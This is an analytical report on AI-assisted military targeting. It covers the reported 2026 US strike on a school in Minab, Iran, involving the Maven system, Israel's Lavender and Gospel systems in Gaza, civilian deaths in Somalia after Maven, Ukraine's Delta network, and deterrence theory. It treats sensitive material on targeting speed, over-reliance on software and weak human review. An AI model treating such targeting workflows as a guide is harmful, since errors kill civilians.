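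Old satellite images may not fully explain why the school was hit. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Those images would date from early 2019, but NDTV also describes a 2018 commercial image that shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the officials' images were older than reported or less clear than the commercial one, or they did show the school and nobody recognised it. A recent image would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

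### A thousand targets in a few days

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express (2026), summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that staff had only days to assess and approve the list because negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack. If they had five days and worked around the clock, they would have had to finish one target about every seven minutes. Several teams can work in parallel, so any one target may have received much more time.

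Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the building, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. Extra reviewers, like spare sensors, help only if they can make different mistakes. If each of the five groups has a 50% chance of catching a wrong target and checks independently, about 3% of wrong targets get past all of them (0.5⁵). If the last four groups rely on the same material as the first and repeat its mistakes, 50% get through.

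Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that critical databases displayed alerts that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes anyway, for what two sources called "expediency". According to The New Arab, the alerts appeared in the software staff used to develop targets and included a request for a fresh check.

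CNN's account of bypassed warnings and Bloomberg's account of high confidence can both be true, since a commander may click past an alert because he feels sure of the target. But they place the fault differently, because the staff in Bloomberg's account didn't know that the entry was doubtful, while those in CNN's were alerted to old entries and their superiors decided that checking would take too long. The published reports don't show whether this building had an alert, who saw it, or how many other targets had one. If half the list had the same alert, it would have given little help in finding the school, but it would also have been a good reason to delay the attack.

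Target vetting, a formal check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, and that it is unclear whether CENTCOM took it. Just Security reads the doctrine more strictly, as requiring current data and a review of all sources for every target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career, for which he could barely find people in 2017.

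The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who looked for civilians, and CENTCOM's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. According to ProPublica, the command refilled "a handful" of these posts for the Iran campaign. With five days to review 1,000 targets, one person would have had to check 200 a day, while a team of ten would have had 20 each and time for a quick look at a recent satellite image of each target.

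But the cuts did not cause the error, because the database was already wrong in 2019. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who joined its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the AP that everyone there knew the lists were out of date. The centre was updating them, but the work ended when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. The cuts removed a chance to correct an old mistake, though it is unclear whether the updates would have reached Minab in time.

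### What the staff expected Maven to do

Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times quotes Palantir's reply that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir also said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both statements may be accurate. If Maven had no function for checking the age of a database entry, it didn't malfunction when it passed the entry on, and the staff would have been relying on it for a check it wasn't designed to make. They apparently assumed that Maven had checked the entry because it didn't flag a problem, which is closer to an error of omission than to following a wrong answer.

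It is less clear how much Maven contributed to the choice of target. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's Claude, the language model then built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. The New Indian Express says only that Maven helped combine information and rank targets, and adds that no published report shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus gave his opinion that a person made the final decision.

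Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* presents the strongest case for the software. Its sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the analysts who build target lists years ahead of a war. They say the analysts either missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school or failed to enter them in the database. Semafor argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. Software could compare a target list with public maps, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, mentions an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth. But the system that people actually used didn't catch the error, and it can't be defended on the grounds that another system could have.

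Just Security suggests a middle position, that Maven may not have created the error but may have "laundered" it. An officer reading an entry in a 1980s database might wonder how old it is, but the same entry on a modern screen, next to a priority and a recommended weapon, may look recently checked. This is plausible, but the public evidence consists of anonymous officials' recollections, and nobody has published the screens the staff saw. Logs showing whether anyone opened the original record would be much better evidence.

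### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It based this on two strikes, one on the school and one on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd that killed 22 people. According to Hindustan Times, the report isn't binding, but prosecutors could eventually use it.

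Just Security had been more doubtful that a war crime was committed. It argued that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that relying on an old database entry hardly meets this standard when anyone could see the fixed building in commercial images. But a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally also requires intent and knowledge, which a stale record doesn't show. Just Security considered it more realistic to prosecute individuals under American military law for neglecting their duty.

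They wrote before CNN reported the bypassed alerts. Their argument against holding commanders criminally responsible assumes that nobody had specifically warned the commanders about the misclassification. A general alert that data is old is not a specific warning that a building is a school, but it makes it harder to argue that the commanders had no reason to check.

The Pentagon has not released its findings, which could settle many of these questions. A general from outside CENTCOM delivered a report in April, according to Cohen, and CENTCOM kept it for further work. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the images and other intelligence. One US official told CNN the inquiry replaced this stage. Another source said both could have been done at the same time, and that CENTCOM had "locked down"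 interviews that might have helped other officers avoid the same mistake while the strikes continued.

In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, said that the report was all but complete and that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it. In late November the Pentagon was still saying that it was investigating, according to *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* ("The Americans' admission of the massacre of the children of Minab"), an article from the semi-official Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency. By comparison, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

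The evidence on Minab is therefore weaker than on the Vincennes, where investigators published a report that quotes the ship's recordings. The officials who spoke about Minab may have reasons to blame the software, the commanders or the analysts, depending on where they work. The unlinked note is the best-supported detail, since Bloomberg, CNN and the AP all report that an analyst or a separate tool had detected the change. Only Bloomberg's sources claim that staff relied too much on Maven.

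### Different faults need different remedies

A rule that would have prevented one of these accidents could have caused another. An order to trust the computer might have saved the passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down over the Strait of Hormuz. But the Patriot crew had been trained to trust their computer, and that training contributed to the deaths of two British airmen.

| Case | Time to decide | The system's information | What people did with it | Possible remedies |
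|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Right | Misread it and reported the opposite | Altitude on the main screen, practice in questioning a first label |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Wrong label | Believed it | Narrower classification rules, training on false alarms, links to other radars |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds, according to the Guard | Wrong bearings | Believed it and fired without permission | Alignment check, closed airspace, a technical block on firing without an order |
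| Minab, 2026 | Days for the whole list | Outdated entry, though reportedly with alerts about old data | Believed the entry and bypassed the alerts | Linked databases, a recent image, entries that expire |

Training people on a machine's typical errors can reduce over-trust. Under-trust means setting aside good information, and the remedy is to make that information easier to see and use. The Vincennes crew hadn't decided to reject Aegis, but good information from it still went unused. Bad data is a separate problem, because even someone whose trust matches the system's average reliability will approve a wrong entry that looks like all the others. Someone has to correct the record or compare it with a source outside the system.

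If CNN's account is correct, Minab involved all three. The staff expected too much of Maven, their commanders gave too little weight to a machine's valid warning, and the database was already wrong. It would then be wrong to conclude that officers should trust machines less, since heeding the alert might have saved the children.

Witnesses at a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026 disagreed about where the problem lay. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can hold hearings but not write laws. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several systems would have the information, time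 and ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement.

Minab supports Mysyshyn's argument about information, since the people who approved the target all relied on the same record. It gives less support to the view that the machine's speed caused the mistake. The administration created the deadline by demanding an overwhelming first day, and the database had been wrong for years before that. Without software, planners might have had a shorter target list and still made the same mistake, as planners did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after using an outdated map.

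Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in the place where an army uses it, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. The question about statistical inference fits software that identifies tanks in pictures, where a small change in the input can produce a very different output, but it has little to do with a database entry that nobody updated. Auditing matters in every case. Aegis had recorded its own data, so Fogarty could show that the airliner was climbing. If investigators can't reconstruct from a future system's records why it ranked a building near the top of a list, they will have only the memories of people who may face punishment.

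### Why accidents do not give a rate

Investigations can explain how a mistake happened but not how often such mistakes happen, because nobody investigates the decisions that turned out well. The captain of USS Sides looked at the same aircraft as the crew of the Vincennes and correctly judged that it was no threat. His judgement is on record only because the Vincennes fired. Hundreds of similar decisions by other captains in the Gulf that year left no such record.

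Patriots destroyed two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but that rate doesn't measure over-trust because on most of those flights no Patriot crew had to decide anything. Measuring over-trust requires knowing how often the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, and how often the crew then fired. If crews fired on two of three mislabelled aircraft, they usually accepted the system's label, but if they fired on two of 200, they caught 99% of its errors.

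A missile that hits an empty warehouse because of an equally outdated entry may never lead to an inquiry, so one school among 1,000 targets does not mean an error rate of one in a thousand. The UN mission examined only two strikes. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a missed clue look more obvious than it was. The analyst's note from 2019 stands out now, but nobody has said how many other notes were in the same tool or how many of them were wrong.

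A military could measure the error rate on its target list by drawing 100 targets at random from the first day's list and having people who had not worked on the campaign compare each one with recent images and local sources. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below about 3%, so a list of 1,000 could still contain up to 30 wrong targets.

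## What the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Somalia and Iran show

Wars test targeting networks on a larger scale than any exercise can, and against opponents who adapt. But the evidence is harder to interpret, because armies publicize their successes and keep most of their records secret. Ukraine is the main example of area denial in practice. The wars in Gaza, Somalia and Iran show more about how armies choose targets, and how quickly.

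### How Ukrainian troops share targets

Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers built much of the country's network themselves, one job at a time. The volunteer group Army SOS developed the app Kropyva ("nettle") in 2014. According to HelloUA (2024), a scout enters an enemy position's coordinates, and the nearest artillery battery receives them and fires. *….and now something entirely different…*, a post in the analyst Tom Cooper's newsletter, adds that guns in several places can use the app to hit one target together. An enemy who fires back has to find each gun separately.

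Ukraine's GIS Arta software matches targets with artillery batteries. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, batteries mark themselves as available, much as taxi drivers do in a phone app. When a user selects a target, the program highlights the batteries within range, taking into account which ammunition suits the target. The sightings come from drones, satellite images, observers with phones, and radars that trace incoming shells back to the gun. New America says a fire mission can follow 30 to 45 seconds after someone detects the target. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second covers 450 to 675 metres in that time, and more while the shell is in flight, so the system's speed helps most against guns and troops that have stopped.

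Delta gives its users a common map. It grew from a single useful application, whereas the Pentagon planned the American effort to connect all the armed services from the top, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Janes reports that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered the use of Delta at every level of the armed forces and wanted it to become the only channel for exchanging data. Vezha, a part of Delta, collects live drone video. Operators watch the video and place markers directly on the map, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*.

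*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an underground command post where software draws coloured frames on the video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where it can't tell them apart. A red frame marks a Russian soldier running along a line of trees, and a duty officer logs his coordinates.

This system meets the test of letting one unit fire on another unit's data, and Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* calls it a kill web. But people still make many of the connections by hand. Unlike a gun crew firing at the same coordinates, the pilot of a small attack drone also gets a second look at the target. The pilot steers using the drone's camera and can turn away if the "tank" turns out to be a tractor.

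Troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in Delta in June 2026, about 6,600 a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. They add over eight million objects to the map each month, about three every second. The August 2025 statement that Janes reported had put the number of targets destroyed at just over 2,000 a day.

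A strike doesn't necessarily destroy its target, though. The ministry counted 820,000 reports on the results of attacks over the past year. If the daily number of strikes rose steadily from 2,000 to 6,600, there were about 1.6 million strikes, and roughly half have no recorded result. Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, seems to be difficult even for a network with this much video.

### A zone in which vehicles cannot move

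Soldiers in Ukraine call the strip on both sides of the front the "kill zone". In 2023 and 2024 it was 3 to 5 kilometres deep, according to a drone officer in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put it at 10 kilometres in October 2025 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s frontline “kill zone” now stretches 10 kilometers deep, top commander says*, 2025). In 2026 Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands a corps near Pokrovsk, put it at 20 to 25 kilometres on each side and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*). NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) gives a similar range of 16 to 32 kilometres in October.

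Much larger figures are based on a different definition. DroneXL (2026) gives a depth of 150 kilometres (93 miles) because it counts the whole area where Ukrainian drones strike supply lines often enough to make movement dangerous. Lorries a hundred kilometres behind the front can still drive, at some risk, while vehicles close to the line hardly move at all.

Taras Myshak, a Ukrainian brigade spokesman, told NPR that one group on foot needed four hours to cover a kilometre because the soldiers hid whenever they heard a drone. Night is no safer, because thermal cameras detect body heat. Supplies increasingly arrive on small ground robots, which also evacuate some of the wounded.

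Attackers have had to stop massing troops, which offensives used to require. Lasiichuk said an infantry fighting vehicle once brought 20 to 30 Russian soldiers close to a Ukrainian position but is now an easy target. Russian soldiers now try to slip through on foot in groups of two or three. Euromaidan Press estimated in May that 60 to 70% of them die before they reach Ukrainian lines. If 65% die, an attacker must send about 29 soldiers to get ten across, and those ten arrive scattered and without armour.

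Offensives across the zone are slow and bring heavy losses, but they can still take ground. Deschide.md's *Ucraina și Rusia se pregătesc pentru bătălia decisivă din Donbas* ("Ukraine and Russia prepare for the decisive battle in Donbas"), relaying a Kyiv Independent analysis, reports that Russia's net gains largely stagnated in 2026. Yet in May and June Russian infantry infiltrated Kostiantynivka and captured much of the town, with heavy support from drones, artillery and glide bombs. A similar infiltration in August 2025 had reached 20 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. Ukraine also made two successful counter-offensives in 2026, one of them through gradual, closely coordinated attacks near Lyman.

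The defender suffers from the same drones. DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026) describes soldiers who spend weeks or months in a cramped shelter that no vehicle can reach, even to collect the wounded. The analyst Rob Lee told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile in many places. Their main job is to spot Russians for the drone crews behind them. This lets Ukraine hold a long front with few people, but the infiltrators look for the gaps of hundreds of metres between positions. Russian drones can also reach the cities that anchor the defence of Donetsk region, which makes those cities hard to supply.

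The zone favours whichever side needs to move less. That is usually the defender, but its advantage shrinks the longer it has to bring in food, ammunition and fresh troops.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the network. Méheut and Konovalova report that Delta is credited with helping to bring Russian advances almost to a standstill. However, the front settled in late 2022, when the zone was a fraction of its present width and Ukraine had barely begun to build a drone industry. Russia, which doesn't have Delta, has made movement on the Ukrainian side about as dangerous. Zelenskyy says Ukraine will make ten million drones in 2026, and NPR puts Russian production at more than seven million. Cheap drones in such numbers, together with mines and artillery, might deny the area even with much poorer software. The network probably helps by reducing the number of drones wasted.

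### What limits automatic recognition

Avengers, the recognition software inside Delta, identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds for each, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures reported by the Modern War Institute. The 70% rate excludes vehicles hidden from the camera. If an area contained 100 Russian vehicles and trees, nets and barns hid 60 of them, the software would find 28 of the remaining 40, or 28% of the total.

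Jamming works earlier in the sequence. If it cuts the drone's video link, the software has nothing to analyse. DroneXL attributes Ukrainian drones' recent gains in reach to a campaign against the Russian jammers and air defences that had kept the drones near the front. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because radio jammers can't interrupt the signal it carries.

Bad weather grounds drones or blinds their cameras, and Lasiichuk says Russian infiltrators wait for it. They also follow riverbeds and woodland. Whatever its original purpose, Russia's switch from vehicles to men on foot works as an adaptation, because a detector that is good at finding vehicles is less useful against infantry.

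The network's links could be a greater weakness than its recognition software. Kropyva communicates by satellite, according to the post in Cooper's newsletter, and GIS Arta's users can connect through military radios, mobile phones or the Starlink satellite service. A network with thousands of drones and guns can depend on one foreign company for many of its connections, and the Kyiv Independent's analysis lists uncertainty about Ukraine's access to Starlink among the problems for its army's plans.

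### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza the dispute is about how Israel's army chose whom and what to bomb. Much of the public detail comes from the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, whose reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described the AI systems Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

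According to Abraham's April 2024 report, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army approved it for wide use after a check of a sample found it was right about 90% of the time. His sources said a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each junior militant's name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is a man catches women listed by mistake, but not male police officers or rescue workers. Even an hour-long review would have missed many of the errors unless the reviewer checked more than the target's sex.

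The Israeli military denied this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts have to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a recorded talk from February 2023 in which an officer of Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The talk undercuts the broad denial that the military uses AI to identify operatives, but it doesn't show how the army used Lavender in this war or how long anyone spent checking a name. The evidence for those claims is still mainly what anonymous officers told reporters.

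*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reported Israeli systems to separate three tasks: deciding which kinds of people are lawful targets, deciding whether a given person is one of them, and finding that person. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, Lavender could classify a fighter correctly, but the tool reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people to their homes, could then place him in a house he had already left, so that only his family was inside when the bomb fell.

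Later reporting put more weight on the standard of evidence commanders accepted than on the 20 seconds a reviewer spent on each target. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that the army had once required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and had reduced this to one at the start of the war. Abraham's sources had already said that the length of the list depended on how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative.

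A hypothetical example shows how much the targeting threshold matters. Software scores 100,000 men, 10,000 of whom are fighters, and commanders choose the score above which a man becomes a target.

| Required score | Men on the list | Fighters | Others | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| Medium | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Low | 20,000 | 9,500 | 10,500 | 53% |

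The software is the same in every row. Moving from the medium score to the low one adds 1,500 fighters and 8,500 other men. A reviewer who sees one name at a time might not notice the change, because each name appears on the same screen in the same format.

This also explains how the reports from Gaza could be true even though Israeli personnel showed no automation bias in the experiment by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky. An officer may distrust the software and still follow an order to spend 20 seconds on each name. The length of the list did not force the army to hurry, either. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 people working twelve-hour shifts could complete in 26 days.

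*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a legal study of the Israeli case, argues that such software does more than assist people, because it now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which also draws on Gaza, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they test it. A sample of a few hundred names can establish an average error rate at one threshold, but that test no longer applies once commanders lower the threshold.

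### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is the only place where an outside group has counted civilian deaths before and after the software arrived. The US military introduced the first Maven models at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a November 2026 investigation for Airwars, compares civilian deaths in the two years before and after that date. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is calculated from those figures.

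| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The average strike also killed more civilians than before, which accounts for the remaining 19 deaths.

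The second change, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could be chance. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, but that alone doesn't show that Maven caused it.

Maven's effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes that year. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The Nation adds that US forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, even if that person posed no threat to the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet attacks beforehand. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes.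 The earlier two-year period therefore mixes about 15 months under the old rules with about nine under the new ones. A better comparison would use only the months after March 2017, when the rules were the same with and without Maven, though nine months may contain too few strikes for a firm conclusion.

The longer record in Somalia suggests that the number of US strikes depends more on who is president than on software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The military kept developing and using Maven under Biden, yet the number of strikes fell by about three quarters. It's unclear how many of these strikes relied on Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

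Counts of American strikes in Somalia are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries also bomb targets there and that monitors can mistake their strikes for American ones.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the Somali figures don't support companies and officials who claim that AI makes targeting more careful. But the figures also can't show that Maven increased the harm per strike. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept itself considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the available cases.

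Shabibi also describes one attack in which the software's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker on his way home, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

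If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as hostile. Better detection gives commanders more objects to judge, and during a night raid they may know very little about any of them.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and press reports put the later pace at 300 to 500 a day. *AI warfare demands a new era of humanitarian law*, a commentary published by the BMJ Group, gives roughly 2,000 targets for the first four days, which fits the other figures because it leaves about 330 a day after the first. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson in Foreign Policy In Focus. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that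 officers used it to pass on an order.

Twenty reviewers who split 1,000 targets between them and worked for 24 hours without a break would have about 29 minutes for each target (20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000). That time shrinks quickly under more realistic assumptions.

| Arrangement for 20 reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 500 a day | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 24 hours | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 96 minutes |
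| Everyone works 12 hours | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 12 hours, and three people review each target separately | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |

These are illustrations, not estimates of what happened. Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed the targets, and 20 is the size of the Army cell in the earlier exercises. Analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war. A bunker they had already studied in detail may have needed only a quick check that nothing had changed, while a newly detected launcher needed a full assessment in minutes. As the strike on the school in Minab showed, preparing targets early is a safe way to save time only if someone makes that check.

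The US military could staff a half-hour review of each of 1,000 targets a day, which would take 500 hours of work, or 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. Responsible Statecraft therefore goes too far in arguing that humans are simply incapable of verifying enough targets for 1,000 daily strikes. The same article makes a better point about what the reviewers can see. If the software doesn't show which features led it to classify a building as a headquarters, an officer can't check that reasoning, even in half an hour.

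### Iran's own denial network

When the United States and Israel struck first in 2026, Iran had spent decades preparing to keep American forces at a distance. It had air-defence radars and missiles inland. Its anti-ship missiles, mines, drones and fast boats along the coast could threaten tankers and warships in the Gulf.

Iran's air defences, parts of which Israel had already destroyed in October 2024 and June 2025, failed to prevent attacks on some 2,000 targets in four days. An air-defence battery is vulnerable when the enemy moves first, because it has to switch on its radar to find aircraft, and the signal gives away its position.

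Iran's ability to endanger others in the region lasted longer. No radar detected the Iranian drone that killed the six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba on the second day. Merchant shipping through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped in March, although US forces were attacking Iran's coast and navy. Crews can keep a drone or a mobile missile in a shed until they need it, and these weapons don't have to succeed often. Hitting one tanker in twenty may close a coast to shipping in practice, because few owners will send a ship, although that success rate against bombers would be far too low for air defences.

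Iran is an imperfect guide to other wars because its air defences were already damaged and faced two of the world's strongest air forces. Ukraine did better in February 2022. It moved many of its mobile launchers shortly before Russia's first strikes, and enough survived to stop Russian aircraft from flying freely over the country. The two cases suggest that a denial network's chances against a first strike depend heavily on how many of its parts can move and hide, and whether they do so in time.

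### Lawful targets and restraint

Even a perfectly accurate network could make war more destructive if Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are right that a shortage of targets has helped keep armies from causing as much destruction as the law allows. Armies also hold back for moral or tactical reasons, which software doesn't remove. But where two sides hate each other, the moral restraints are already weak, and the shortage of targets may be the main restraint left.

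Under the law, commanders assess proportionality one attack at a time, and no step in the procedure requires them to weigh the total harm. An army can therefore do enormous harm without breaking a rule. For example, if 10,000 attacks were each expected to kill two civilians and each was important enough to justify those deaths, all of them could be lawful, and together they would be expected to kill 20,000 civilians.

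There is some evidence that targets were scarce. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that Israel's air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier operations in Gaza, and that the army set up a special division to solve the problem. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it attacked 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days, at most 120 a day.

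But states may destroy just as much without such software. Russian forces ruined Grozny in 1999 and 2000 and Mariupol in 2022, largely with ordinary artillery and bombs. An army short of precise targets may shell a whole district instead, in which case a better target list could save lives. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel also set out to destroy Hamas, a far larger aim than it had in 2014. That alone could account for much of the faster pace.

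The other wars suggest that listing targets faster adds destruction only where an army has weapons and the will to use them but lacks targets. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose and fell depending on who was president. Ukraine's troops log forty objects in Delta for every drone strike, and although many of those objects aren't targets, drones and pilots are probably scarcer than things to attack. Israel's army in Gaza came close to meeting all three conditions, as did American and Israeli forces at the start of the war with Iran.

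Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. Attacks expected to kill more than a fixed number of civilians could be presumed illegal, or commanders could be limited to high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that someone would have to define "high-value", and that a defender who knew the number could place its fighters among enough civilians to exceed it.

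## The theory of deterrence applied to kill webs

The owners of a kill web hope it will deter attacks so that they never have to use it. Wars provide little evidence on whether this works, because attacks that never happened leave few traces. Deterrence theorists therefore reason from incentives, and they disagree. Some expect a strong defensive network to make war less likely, while others expect it to make a crisis more dangerous because each side may see an advantage in destroying the other's network first.

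### Why denial should discourage an attack

Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, and theorists still use the distinction. Denial is attractive partly because an attacker finds it easy to believe. A country that threatens to bomb an invader's cities must later decide whether to carry out the threat and risk retaliation, whereas an attacker already expects soldiers to fire at a column crossing their river.

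John Mearsheimer argued in his 1983 book *Conventional Deterrence* that leaders tend to start conventional wars when they expect to win quickly, and that the prospect of a long war of attrition usually deters them. Quick victories have mostly required massed armour that breaks through and keeps moving, which is what a kill web is best at stopping. But Mearsheimer also described attacks with limited aims, in which an army seizes a small piece of territory by surprise and then defends it. A kill web is less useful against these if the troops arrive before the defender has decided to fire. Once they have dug in, the original defender has to attack, and the other side's kill web exposes its forces to heavy losses.

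Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours if defence is easier than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When they can't tell them apart, a neighbour may treat even a purely defensive build-up as preparation for war.

Biddle and Oelrich (2016), in *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific*, considered what would happen if the United States and China both had mature area-denial networks in about 2040 and neither could outspend the other. Radars can easily pick out a ship on the sea or an aircraft in the sky, but a missile truck among houses, trees and other trucks is much harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, American searchers couldn't confirm that they had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher. Launchers on land would therefore tend to survive and make the nearby sea and air dangerous for the other side.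 Each side would control the area around its own territory, and much of the South and East China Seas would become a "no-man's-sea" in which neither could move freely.

An invasion by sea would then be very hard for anyone. If Taiwan had its own missiles and American help, China couldn't keep enough ships afloat to supply an army there. But denial can redirect an attack instead of preventing it. Biddle and Oelrich expect China could stop merchant ships from reaching Taiwan, and consider a blockade its most viable option by 2040. They think a blockade is less likely to escalate than bombing that does similar economic damage, because it kills fewer people and leaves the other side to decide whether to start shooting.

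Their result depends on both countries using complicated technology well and continuing to modernise. Some of the weapons they recommend for the United States, such as missiles that can destroy satellites, look provocative. They acknowledge that the two countries might therefore have to compete more militarily to have calmer political relations.

### A model of the attacker's choice

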